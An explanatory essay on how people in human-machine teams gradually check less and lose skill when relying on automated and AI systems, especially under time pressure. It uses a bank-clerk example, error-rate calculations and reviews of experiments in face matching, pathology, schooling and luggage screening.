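# Gradual Loss of Human Autonomy in Human-Machine Teams Under Time Pressure, and How to Detect Over-Reliance Early

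## What it means for a human-machine team to lose autonomy

A human-machine team is one or more people and an automated system that share a task, with a person formally responsible for some of the decisions. Airline crews have worked this way with autopilots for decades. Doctors now read scans with the help of software, and programmers approve code written by AI systems. Automation researchers have long worried that people in such teams check less, practise less and decide less as the machine proves reliable. If results stay good, nobody has much reason to investigate until the machine fails.

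In an invented example, Marta clears payments at a bank. Software marks each large transfer "release" or "hold", and she has sixty seconds to confirm the mark or overrule it. In her first week she opens the customer's account history every time, which takes about forty seconds. The software is wrong roughly once in a hundred transfers. By spring she opens the history for one transfer in five, mostly the odd-looking ones. By autumn she opens it for almost none, and the bank's fraud losses have barely changed.

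Whether Marta has lost autonomy depends on what one means by it, because at least three things could have declined:

- Skill, the ability to do the task unaided. If the software went down, could Marta still pick out the fraudulent transfers?
- Checking, meaning whether she examines the software's output before she accepts it.
- Decision authority, the power to determine what is done, as distinct from the formal duty to sign it off. Marta's name is on every transfer either way.

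Each can fall without the others. In spring, Marta may be as good at spotting fraud as she ever was but not be looking, and she could start again the same afternoon. If she instead reads every history carefully but always with the software's verdict already on the screen, she never has to form the first suspicion herself. After two years, she may be slow and unsure when given only a list of transfers, even though she still checks every case carefully.

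*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) discusses a real case of lost authority involving NarxCare, software that predicts whether a patient who asks for opioids might be addicted to them. The software screens the patient's whole history of medication purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet. The doctor may know that the painkillers were for a pet, but doctors who prescribe more than the software advises are labelled overprescribers and risk losing their licence and even being prosecuted. So a fully skilled doctor who checks every output can see that one is wrong and still follow it.

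### Reliance, trust and the ways they go wrong

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a machine's output, so an observer can in principle count it. Trust is defined in Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their model, beliefs about the machine influence trust. Trust then combines with factors such as workload and self-confidence to influence the intention to rely, which leads to reliance only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator can trust a machine and intend to use it but not have time to switch it on. A questionnaire about trust is therefore at best indirect evidence of what people do.

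Over-reliance is accepting wrong output, or checking less than the machine's error rate and the stakes warrant. The main distinctions come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who divided people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is their word for over-reliance. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, often because of false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for human performance, leaving the operator to do whatever remains. Misuse and disuse are both common, according to *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), so a fall in reliance is not necessarily an improvement.

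The definition counts too little checking as over-reliance, as well as the acceptance of wrong output, so Marta can over-rely even in a week when the software makes no mistakes. Early detection needs this because it has to find over-reliance before an error occurs. The drawback is that somebody has to say how much checking is warranted, and reasonable people will differ. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, also treat over-reliance as a behaviour, and as usually unintentional. They distinguish it from overdependence, a lasting pattern in which a person substitutes the machine for their own judgment and learning.

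Over-reliance overlaps with two narrower terms, automation bias and complacency. Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Complacency is monitoring a machine less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Complacency can go on for months without causing an error, whereas automation bias appears only when the machine is wrong. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in a 2010 review that the two overlap and that both result from how people allocate attention.

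Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after doing it with a machine for some time. A trainee who never learned the task has not been deskilled, but the team is just as short of skill. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) raises the possibility that people who work with AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, will never develop the knowledge they need to step in.

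Measuring a loss of autonomy requires a few more terms. An outcome measure, such as the bank's fraud losses, records the team's final results without separating Marta's contribution from the software's, so good outcomes can hide a decline in checking. A behavioural indicator records how people use the machine, such as how long Marta spends on a history, or her override rate, which is the share of outputs she rejects or changes. The catch rate is the share of the machine's errors that the human notices and stops. Since real errors may be rare, an employer might measure the catch rate with seeded errors, which are known errors placed in the work on purpose. An unassisted test measures the person's performance with the machine switched off.

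When the output is a number, researchers can also use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the machine's, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). If Marta puts the chance of fraud at 20%, sees the software's estimate of 80%, and settles on 65%, she has moved 45 of the 60 percentage points between the two estimates, a weight of 0.75.

### The ironies of automation

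*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mostly about process plants such as chemical works, makes the classic argument that good machines weaken the people who supervise them. Bainbridge considers a designer who regards operators as unreliable and automates as much as possible, leaving them only the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, these tasks are watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge argues that automation makes people worse at both.

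Operators need practice to take over control from an automated system. Experienced operators can move a plant smoothly to a new setting with few adjustments, while a novice makes it swing around the target. Operators lose their fine timing without practice, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may now be a novice. They also lose knowledge of the plant, because people recall best what they recall often. Operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which is when they need more skill than average.

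Operators also need to know what the plant is doing right now. Manual operators came into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to step in at once has very little information to work from.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on a nearly uneventful source for more than about half an hour. Operators also will not monitor a machine well once it has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can copy down figures without taking them in. The plant has a computer because it can decide faster, or on more factors, than a person can, so even an attentive operator cannot follow its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.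 The operator must still approve those decisions but has lost much of the basis for refusing them.

The most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to intervene, may require the most spending on operator training.

Bainbridge cites studies for some steps of the argument but gives no figure for how fast plant operators lose their skill. The paper also contains a small counterexample, which suggests that automation alone does not make operators passive. At one automated plant, management had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. Bainbridge connects this with what skill means to people, including their status at work.

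### Autonomy within a domain of expertise

Bainbridge wrote about performance, while Buijsman and colleagues ask what happens to self-government within a specific domain, such as a radiologist's autonomy in reading scans. On their account, this autonomy has two components. Skilled competence is the ability to make informed judgments within the domain, and authenticity requires that the values behind those judgments are the person's own.

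Competence here includes metacognition, the ability to monitor and steer one's own thinking. Skilled users of a tool know when to stop relying on it. A broken shovel looks broken, and radiologists learn to recognise how MRI scans go wrong, so they pause a scan when the patient fails to hold their breath. AI systems mostly lack such warning signs and can be badly wrong with high stated confidence. Even a fully skilled person may therefore have no good way to tell which outputs to question. On this account, that is already a loss of autonomy during use, before any skill has faded.

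Buijsman and colleagues expect two kinds of deskilling over longer periods. In cognitive deskilling, people lose touch with the information they need to maintain their judgment. In metacognitive deskilling, they lose confidence in their judgment, so they defer to the machine even when they could catch its error. As evidence, they cite financial professionals who reported knowing less about their customers, and about how to work without support, as their reliance grew. They also cite auditors who had worked mainly with support systems and did worse at audit tasks than colleagues of similar experience. The first finding is self-reported and the second compares groups. Neither tracks the same people from month to month, so neither shows whether the decline was gradual or sudden.

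Authenticity fits less neatly into the split between skill, checking and authority. In an experiment by Vicente and Matute, people who classified medical images with biased AI help kept making more errors than an unassisted group after the help stopped. The experiment tested only one unaided task afterwards, so it is unclear how long the effect lasts. Marta might likewise keep her eye for detail and her power to overrule the software, while gradually adopting its criteria for what makes a customer suspicious.

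On this view, not every loss counts as harm. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided, but who produces better code with an assistant than before, may have made a good trade. Most people have made a similar trade with the calculator, which rarely fails and whose serious failures are easy to spot. The comparison doesn't hold if Marta is there to catch the software's mistakes, because her skill is then the safeguard.

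### Time scales, and the shape of the loss

A loss of autonomy is gradual if repeated measurements of the same people fall in many small steps. These steps look different on different time scales.

Within a session, over minutes or hours, a person's attention fades, but their skill is very unlikely to. If Marta gradually lost autonomy in this way, she would open fewer histories in her fourth hour than in her first and be back to normal the next morning.

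Over months of use, the morning level itself would fall. Lee and See describe a loop that could cause this. When people rely on a machine, they can see it work, which builds their trust. They may then monitor it less often, and their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults.

As employers reorganise work and training over the years, a team can lose skill even if no individual does. Bainbridge suspected in 1983 that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) raises a similar concern, that the tasks given to AI agents first are the ones junior staff learn from. Gradual loss would then mean that each cohort is slightly less skilled than the one before. Authority can also shift over years, probably in jumps. Once the bank sets staffing levels by assuming that a transfer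 takes ten seconds, Marta cannot go back to checking transfers even if she wants to.

"Gradual" is a common word for all this. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), for example, describes a "capability erosion" in which users gradually hand over reasoning and decisions. But the word makes a claim about shape, and that claim has rivals:

- An abrupt switch. The same loop between trust and reliance can push people to fully automatic or fully manual control, Lee and See note. A slightly more trusting person engages the machine, sees it work and trusts it more, while a slightly warier colleague goes the other way.
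- A one-off adjustment that then stays stable. People learn roughly how often the machine errs, cut their checking to match, and leave it there. If they cut it to the right level, this is not over-reliance at all.
- No loss. People keep checking as before and keep their skill, or, like the night shift in Bainbridge's plant, take the controls back.

Gradual and sudden losses of autonomy are hard to tell apart from a group average. If a hundred clerks each abruptly stop checking the machine's output, on different dates spread over a year, the department's average rate of checking will fall smoothly. Anyone who has only the average will report a gradual decline that no clerk went through.

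What looks like a gradual decline in checking can also be the early part of a one-off adjustment. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation can account for how trust changes over time. The simplest such equation is dT/dt = (L − T)/τ, where T is trust, L is the level of trust that the machine's current performance supports, and τ sets how slowly the person adjusts. If L is fixed, trust closes about 63% of the gap in time τ and then levels off. If checking changes in the same way, a study that stops early will record a gradual loss, even though a longer study would have shown checking settle at a new level.

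### What time pressure could add

Most obviously, time pressure leaves people less time to check. Marta needs forty seconds to go through a history. If the bank cuts her limit from sixty seconds to thirty, she cannot finish, whatever she thinks of the software. If lack of time is why she stopped checking, she should start again when the bank restores the limit, unless she has lost the habit by then.

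Pressure could also make each check cause more delay, even if Marta can still do it. Suppose an error that gets through takes the bank a hundred minutes to clean up, and the software errs once in a hundred transfers. A check that always catches the error then saves a minute on average and takes forty seconds, so it is worth doing. If the queue builds until each second Marta spends causes two seconds of delay elsewhere, the same check causes eighty seconds of delay and is no longer worth doing. In symbols, a check is worth doing while pL > cv, where p is the chance of an error, L the loss it would cause, c the length of the check and v the value of a second. Pressure raises v. A good track record lowers p, or at least Marta's estimate of it. At one error in two hundred, the check saves only thirty seconds on average and is not worth doing even in a quiet hour. So pressure may bring forward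 a decline in checking that reliability would have caused anyway.

People presumably make this calculation only roughly, if at all. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may default to accepting output unverified when a task demands more time and mental capacity than they have. Skipping a check isn't over-reliance if the check isn't worth the time once everyone's stakes are counted. Marta probably considers the queue in front of her but not the customer's savings.

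Time pressure can also make people rely on the machine less. In Marta's job it makes them rely on it more, because the verdict is already on the screen and accepting it takes one keystroke. Where using the machine takes effort, people in a hurry may do without it. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation of operators who let the computer do most of the work when the workload was light but overrode it much more often when the workload was heavy.

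## Why good results can hide declining human checks

Most employers already count mistakes, so a bank that wondered whether Marta was still checking would probably start with how many transfers go wrong. That number depends both on how often the software errs and on how often she stops it. If she never spoils a correct output, then

E = m(1 − q),

where E is the team's error rate, m is the machine's error rate and q is the catch rate.

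Suppose the software makes errors in 1% of transfers and Marta catches 60% of those errors. In 10,000 transfers, the software makes 100 errors and 40 get past her. If her catch rate falls to 20%, 80 get past her. She now catches a third as many errors, but the bank sees only 40 more bad transfers in 10,000, a rise from 0.4% to 0.8%.

The bank's results may not show that Marta is catching a smaller share of the errors. Suppose the supplier improves the software over the same year, so that it errs in only 0.5% of transfers. It now makes 50 errors in 10,000 transfers, Marta stops 10, and 40 get through, as many as before. No amount of data on results would reveal the change. The bank would find out if the software got worse. If fraudsters found a trick that raised its error rate to 5%, Marta would let 400 bad transfers through in 10,000, compared with 200 if she still checked as well as she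 used to, assuming the new trick is about as hard to spot as the old ones.

The catch rate can mislead too, because it also depends on how hard the errors are to spot. Suppose half of the original hundred errors were obvious and Marta caught all fifty. The other half were subtle, and she caught ten. If the supplier then fixes the obvious ones, fifty subtle errors remain and she still catches ten. Her catch rate has dropped from 60% to 20%, though she is working as she did before. So a falling catch rate is evidence of weaker checking only if the errors stay about equally hard to spot.

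People also spoil correct output sometimes. If Marta wrongly overrules a share s of the software's correct verdicts, the formula becomes

E = m(1 − q) + (1 − m)s.

If the machine gets 1% of cases wrong and the operator catches 60% of those errors, her checks reduce the team's total errors only if she wrongly changes less than about 0.6% of the correct outputs. At that threshold, she adds as many errors as she removes. If she then checks a third as much, and both her catch rate and her rate of wrong changes fall to a third of their earlier levels, the team's error rate stays at about 1%. If her rate of wrong changes starts above the threshold, the team's results improve as she checks less.

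### How many cases it takes to notice

Even if the software never changes, chance makes small differences in error rates hard to see. The usual approximation for comparing two proportions, p₁ and p₂, is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where n is the number of cases needed in each period. The 7.85 reflects two conventions: an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed.

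To detect a rise from 0.4% to 0.8%, the bank needs about 5,800 transfers before the change and 5,800 after it. If Marta clears 200 a day, each period takes 29 working days. With seeded errors, the bank would need only about twenty per period to detect a fall from 60% to 20%, although the approximation is rough for samples this small and a stricter test needs closer to thirty. If the software's errors were ten times rarer, the bank would need about 59,000 ordinary transfers per period, but still only about twenty seeded errors.

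The gap is so large because 99 in 100 transfers contain no error, so they can't be used to tell whether Marta would have caught one. The bank could do better with its ordinary data if it traced every error the software made, including the ones she stopped. About 2,000 transfers would include 20 real errors. But the bank would have to check whether each transfer contained an error, both for those she held and for those she released.

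These figures are for a large fall, and detecting the decline early is much harder. To detect a drop in the catch rate from 60% to 50%, the bank needs about 385 seeded errors per period, or about 70,000 ordinary transfers. Seeding errors is far more efficient than waiting for results, but a handful a month won't show the start of a gradual decline in one clerk's checking.

### When nobody knows the right answer

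All of this assumes that the bank eventually learns which transfers were wrong, but it often learns late. A customer may take weeks to notice a missing payment, and by then Marta has cleared thousands more transfers. The bank never learns of some errors. If it discovers only half of the missed frauds, it sees a rise from 0.2% to 0.4%, and the number of transfers it needs per period doubles to about 11,700. Wrongly held payments are even harder to count, because when the software marks an honest payment "hold" and Marta confirms it, the customer may just pay some other way.

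Other tasks have no agreed right answer to check against later. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that most research on over-reliance has dealt with fields such as medicine and programming, where somebody can check the output against a standard. They argue that over-reliance is harder to detect, and may matter more, when people defer to a language model about a life choice or an ethical question. A model's answer can also be partly right, which makes it unclear what counts as catching the error.

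Incident reports don't reliably show whether people are checking AI outputs less. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and failures. The yearly number of incidents involving over-reliance grew between 2015 and 2025, but so did the use of AI, and over-reliance accounted for a sustained share of all incidents over the decade. A database of failures also omits cases where people accepted an output without checking it and nothing went wrong.

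### An experiment in schools

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. The experiment shows how much people's results with a machine can differ from what they can do without it. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design in detail.

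About fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions covering about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students worked through practice problems, then took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. Only the practice period differed between groups. One group of classes had their textbooks and notes. Another had a chatbot based on GPT-4, a language model from 2023, that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had a tutor built on the same model, which was given the correct solution and common student mistakes and instructed to offer hints without revealing the answer.

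| | Practice score, against textbook group | Unaided exam score, against textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | no detectable difference |

A school that looked only at practice scores would have concluded that both the unrestricted chatbot and the guided tutor were a great success. Students also misjudged the tools' effects. Those who used the chatbot did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, and those who used the tutor thought they had done better than they had.

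The experiment also provides some evidence about whether students checked the chatbot's work. When the researchers repeatedly asked the unrestricted chatbot for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Students know arithmetic fairly well, so if they had been reading the solutions, they should have caught arithmetic errors more often than errors in method. But both kinds of error lowered practice scores by similar amounts. The errors in method also did not measurably carry over to the matching exam problems, though they might have if students had studied the faulty solutions and believed them. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were mostly copying.

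In the terms used for Marta, the practice score is an outcome measure and the exam is an unassisted test. The match is imperfect because these students were still learning the material, so the exam shows skill they failed to gain rather than skill they lost. The exam also came straight after the practice, so it can't show whether a deficit grows over months. The guided tutor used the same underlying model but withheld the answers, and it did no detectable damage, which suggests that the harm depends on how people use the machine.

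Good results with a machine may also hide improvement in people's own skills. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) compares the school experiment with a study of 5,172 customer-support agents whose software suggested replies during live chats. The agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and they kept some of that gain when the software went down. Like the Turkish exam, the outages showed how people performed without the machine, but they are weaker evidence because they were not a planned test. A good score with the machine on is therefore possible whether people are getting better or worse at the job.

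### When less checking is the right amount

Marta may be checking less because less checking is now appropriate, in which case her falling catch rate isn't necessarily a problem. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this objection to research on complacency in 2000. In a passage that Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes, they object that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for missing signals when poor system design may be at fault. They argue more broadly that less monitoring counts as complacency only if it falls below the optimal amount. Someone who watches ten instruments can check each one at the optimal rate and still miss a failure that happens between two checks. So neither a missed failure nor a drop in checking is enough to prove complacency.

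To apply this to Marta, somebody has to work out how much checking is optimal. The earlier comparison of a check's cost with the loss it prevents assumed that a check always catches the error. If it catches only some errors, it is worth making when

m × q × L > K,

where q is now the chance that a single check catches an error if there is one, L is the loss from an error that gets through and K is the full cost of the check, delay included. With a 1% error rate, a 60% chance of catching an error and a loss of $500, a check is worth $3. It pays at a cost of $2, but not if a long queue pushes the cost to $4.

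Marta needn't check every transfer or none, because some are more likely to contain errors than others. If opening the history costs $2, she should open it whenever she thinks the chance of an error is above about 0.67%. If it costs $4, the threshold rises to about 1.33%. A busy, sensible clerk would therefore check only the unusual transfers, much as Marta did by spring.

The rule also applies to the earlier example, in which the software improved and her catch rate fell. At a 0.5% error rate, a check is worth $1.50 but costs $2, so her lower catch rate could be a correct response to better software rather than a hidden decline.

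A fuller calculation would include the harm Marta does when she overrules a correct verdict. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* analyzes whether a person or a machine should detect faults. It lists what such a calculation requires: the rates of misses and false alarms for both, the benefit or harm from right and wrong decisions, and the prior probability of a failure. A bank might have decent estimates for some of these, but probably not all.

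Estimates of optimal monitoring can overturn a finding of complacency. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how often people in a flight simulation should look at each of several tasks, one of them automated, and applies the answer to data from an earlier experiment. People whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently than the others. But they became more efficient over time, and growing complacency would have made them less so. The best strategy in that model is the same however reliable the automation is, whereas in Marta's case a check becomes less valuable with every improvement in the software. How much checking is warranted therefore depends partly on the choice of model.

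The objection is a good one, and it shows that a fall in checking is not always over-reliance. It is less reassuring over long periods, because the simple rule assumes m and q are fixed and known. Marta learns the software's error rate partly by checking. If that rate rises to 5%, a check is worth $15, but a clerk who has stopped checking will keep skipping it until the losses appear. Some random checks are worth making to find out whether the error rate has changed, even when no single check pays for itself.

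Her ability to catch errors may also depend on practice. If it falls from 60% to 20%, a check at the original 1% error rate is worth only $1, and under the rule she should stop checking even in a quiet hour. Each decision to skip a check is then correct given her current skill, but skipping many checks may have caused that skill to decline.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong advice

Even a complete record of what Marta accepted and rejected wouldn't show whether she follows the software too often, or about as often as she should but in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these two problems. It defines the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the machine's recommendation when it differs from their own. It then compares the person's score with that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the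 same case and both recommendations, and always picks the one more likely to lead to a good result.

Suppose Marta writes down her own verdict before she sees the software's, and the two differ in 100 transfers. Only two verdicts are possible, so exactly one is right each time, the software's in 70 transfers and Marta's in 30. If the information on the screen were good enough, an ideal decision-maker would follow the software in only those 70 and get all 100 right. Marta follows it in 80, of which it is right in 60 and wrong in 20. She also rejects it in 10 transfers where it is wrong, so she gets 70 right in total, the same as if she had accepted every software verdict without reading it.

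Her shortfall is 30. Someone who also followed the software 80 times, but chose those times perfectly, would get 90 right. So relying too often costs her 10 right answers, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other 20 are discrimination loss, the cost of failing to tell good advice from bad. (They divide both by the most that combining person and machine could add over the better of the two alone, here also 30, which gives one-third and two-thirds.)

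Counting all twenty of Marta's wrong acceptances as over-reliance would imply that she should trust the software less, which could lower her accuracy. If she rejected ten more of the verdicts she now accepts, picked at random, she would lose about 7.5 right answers and gain about 2.5. She needs to know where the software tends to fail. Unlike the more common definition, this account doesn't treat every acceptance of a wrong output as over-reliance, because a person can accept one after judging the odds correctly.

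Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in real data when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of their shortfall came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. The main figures compare people with an ideal decision-maker fitted too closely to the data, a standard no real person could reach, but a more conservative calculation supported the same conclusions.

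In another reanalysed experiment, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better that even an ideal decision-maker would gain almost nothing from the human's opinion. A decline in human judgment would therefore barely affect the results of a team like that.

The distinction matters for anyone who monitors how often people overrule a machine. Suppose that a year ago Marta also overruled the software in 20 of 100 disagreements, and was right every time. She would have scored 90. Today her override rate is the same, but she is right in only ten of the twenty and scores 70. To see the difference, the bank would need to know which verdicts were correct and what Marta thought before she saw the software's answer, but its screen shows her that answer first.

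## Experiments that put people under time pressure

Experimenters can learn what people would have decided alone by having them commit to an answer before seeing any advice. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) used this method with a task that passport officers perform, deciding whether two photographs show the same person.

Hua and colleagues asked 129 members of the public, who probably had no experience of face matching, to judge 78 pairs of faces. Each pair appeared on the screen for two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered "same" or "different" with no time limit and rated their confidence. They then saw the verdict of a simulated face-recognition system and could change their answer. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time, or on 72 of the 78 pairs.

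| Viewing time | First answers correct | Final answers correct | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

(The figures for first answers follow from the averages that Hua and colleagues report.)

The system helped at every viewing time, and it helped most when the faces were shown most briefly. Participants also changed their answers more often at two seconds than at ten, which Hua and colleagues take as a sign of greater reliance. They saw the same pattern in an earlier experiment with easier faces, but it was not statistically significant.

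The extra changes have a simpler explanation, which Hua and colleagues acknowledge. People whose first answers are worse will disagree with an accurate system more often, so they have more answers to change. The share of wrong first answers gives a rough estimate of how often participants and the system disagreed. By that estimate, participants gave way in about 48% of disagreements at two seconds, 49% at five and 46% at ten, so reliance, as Guo and colleagues define it, barely changed. Time pressure mostly made people worse at matching faces, and they deferred to the system about as readily as they did with more time.

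Hua and colleagues had also expected people in a hurry to accept more of the system's errors. On the pairs the system got wrong, participants' accuracy dropped after they saw its verdict, by 44% of its starting value at two seconds, 45% at five and 31% at ten. The differences between these drops were not statistically significant (p = 0.29, meaning chance alone would produce differences at least this large 29% of the time), although the smaller drop at ten seconds was in the expected direction.

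The experiment could hardly have detected such an effect. The system misjudged only two pairs at each viewing time, so a participant's score on them could only be 0, 50 or 100%. The 129 participants gave 258 answers to these pairs at each viewing time. Only answers that were initially right can show someone giving in to bad advice, and the published figures imply that about 115 of the 258 were. Distinguishing a 31% rate of giving in from a 44% rate takes roughly 205 such answers per condition. Hua and colleagues deliberately kept errors rare so that the system would resemble a modern one, and they call for a longer experiment with more errors.

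The faces had also disappeared by the time the advice arrived, so participants could check it only against their memory. They seem to have relied on their confidence in their first answer instead. Participants who had guessed at first switched to the system's verdict on 30% of trials when it was right and 33% when it was wrong. Those who had been definite switched on 6.7% of trials in both cases. Marta, by contrast, can still open the customer's history after she sees the verdict. The face-matching experiment therefore shows how willing people are to defer, but not whether a deadline makes them stop checking evidence that is still available.

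### How far experts move towards the machine

Pathologists often estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because some genetic tests are unreliable when that percentage is too low. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, to do this for 20 images. Two weeks later the experts judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The estimates came from a real AI model, and about half were very accurate, while many of the rest were far off.

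The AI reduced the experts' average error from about 14 percentage points to 12. To count automation bias, Rosbach and colleagues used the 25% threshold that one kind of DNA test requires. They counted a case when an expert's unaided estimate was on the correct side of the threshold but the AI's estimate and the expert's aided estimate were both on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 aided estimates, or about 7%, 19 with the countdown and 19 without it.

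The 7% is a share of all aided estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it isn't the share of the AI's errors that experts accepted. The equal counts of nineteen also don't show that time pressure has no effect, because detecting a rise from 7% to 10% would take about 1,350 estimates per condition, and the study had 280.

The errors were larger under time pressure. In the nineteen cases with a countdown, the experts' final estimates were 28 points from the truth on average, compared with 19 points in the cases without one. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same experiment, adds that the experts moved further towards the AI's wrong estimate under the countdown. Both reports conclude that pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more frequent.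 However, the evidence for greater severity is thin, because individual errors varied so much that a gap of eight or nine points between two groups of nineteen could easily be chance.

The better evidence comes from all the estimates together, through the weight of advice:

weight = (F − I) / (A − I),

where I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. An expert who starts at 40%, sees the AI's 60% and settles on 55% has a weight of 0.75. People typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, while moving halfway would generally be rational if the advice is independent and well meant.

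The weight is undefined when the expert and the AI start with the same estimate, such as 60%, because the denominator is zero. This is a problem because agreement is exactly when a busy person might stop checking. When the two nearly agree, small changes in the expert's estimate produce extreme weights. For example, an expert who moves from 58% to 55% after seeing the AI's 60% gets a weight of −1.5. Researchers often cut such values off at 0 and 1, which hides cases where the expert overshot the advice or moved away from it.

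Rosbach and colleagues instead used a normalised version, |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|), which always lies between 0 and 1. It also gives 0.75 in the example of 40, 60 and 55, but it does not account for the direction of the change. If the expert starts at 40%, sees 60% and moves away to 20%, the ordinary weight is −1 but the normalised one is 0.33, the same as if the expert had moved a third of the way towards the AI's estimate.

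By the normalised measure, reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). In a regression that predicted each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's, the AI's share of the influence rose similarly, from 0.41 to 0.48. The effect seems real but modest. When an expert and the AI are 20 points apart, an extra 0.06 moves the expert's final estimate about one point closer to the AI's.

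The two-week gap makes it less likely that experts remembered their first answers. But nobody repeated the task without the AI, so ordinary inconsistency between the two sessions could account for some of the shifts in their answers and some of the 38 reversals.

The experts' confidence in the aided estimates barely changed under time pressure. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an analysis of the same experiment, reports average confidence of 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it. A hospital could not have detected its pathologists' growing reliance by asking how sure they felt.

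The weight of advice also requires a single number from both the person and the machine, which most work doesn't produce. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, propose a measure for open-ended tasks. They record the steps a person takes with an AI tool, then use a language model to estimate how many steps an average person would need without it. If someone takes 12 steps and the estimate is 20, the score is 0.4, because the tool saved 8 of the 20 steps.

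Forty experienced freelance programmers had either one hour or four to build a small web application with any AI tools they liked. Their average score on the measure was 0.451 with one hour and 0.308 with four (p = 0.018). Two better-known measures showed no statistically significant difference between the groups. Self-reported mental load was almost identical. The share of AI-written code in the final product was 15% with one hour and 5% with four, but with only twenty people in each group, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.072).

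Whether time pressure appears to matter can depend on what the researcher measures. The experiment is weaker as evidence about time pressure itself, because Padmakumar and colleagues assumed that deadlines raise reliance and used that assumption to test their score. Readers who doubt the assumption have less reason to trust the score.

### Harsh deadlines and good machines

Some experiments do not find that people rely more on a machine under time pressure. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had 45 novices look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags, with either five or ten seconds per bag. For half the bags, an automated aid gave its result before the search began. Participants viewed each image through a small window that they moved with the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of each bag they inspected.

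Accuracy was 83.7% with the five-second limit and 90.4% with the ten-second limit. Rieger and colleagues found that the aid's effects on accuracy, speed and the area searched were no larger under the shorter limit. When a bag contained no weapon, participants with the aid searched less of it, but the reduction was about the same under both limits.

Rieger and colleagues suggest that participants had little reason to depend on the aid. It was right for 85% of bags, and people did slightly better without it (88.3%) than with it (86.3%). If Marta's software were less accurate than she was, a longer queue would be a poor reason to start following it. People seem to have more reason to depend on a more reliable aid. Hua and colleagues describe a medical search experiment by Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey in which the aid was highly reliable. Under time pressure, people searched the images less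 when they had the aid, and the aid made up for the loss in performance that the pressure caused.

The severity of the deadline probably matters too. Rieger and colleagues note that earlier experiments by Stephen Rice and others, which did find more dependence under pressure, used much harsher limits. Whether a limit is harsh depends on how long the task takes. With ten seconds available, luggage screeners took about three seconds to find a weapon and six and a half to clear a bag that had none. A five-second limit therefore usually left enough time to find a weapon but cut short many searches that would have cleared a bag. In face matching, people without a time limit typically answer in five or six seconds, so a ten-second limit adds hardly any pressure, while a two-second limit is severe.

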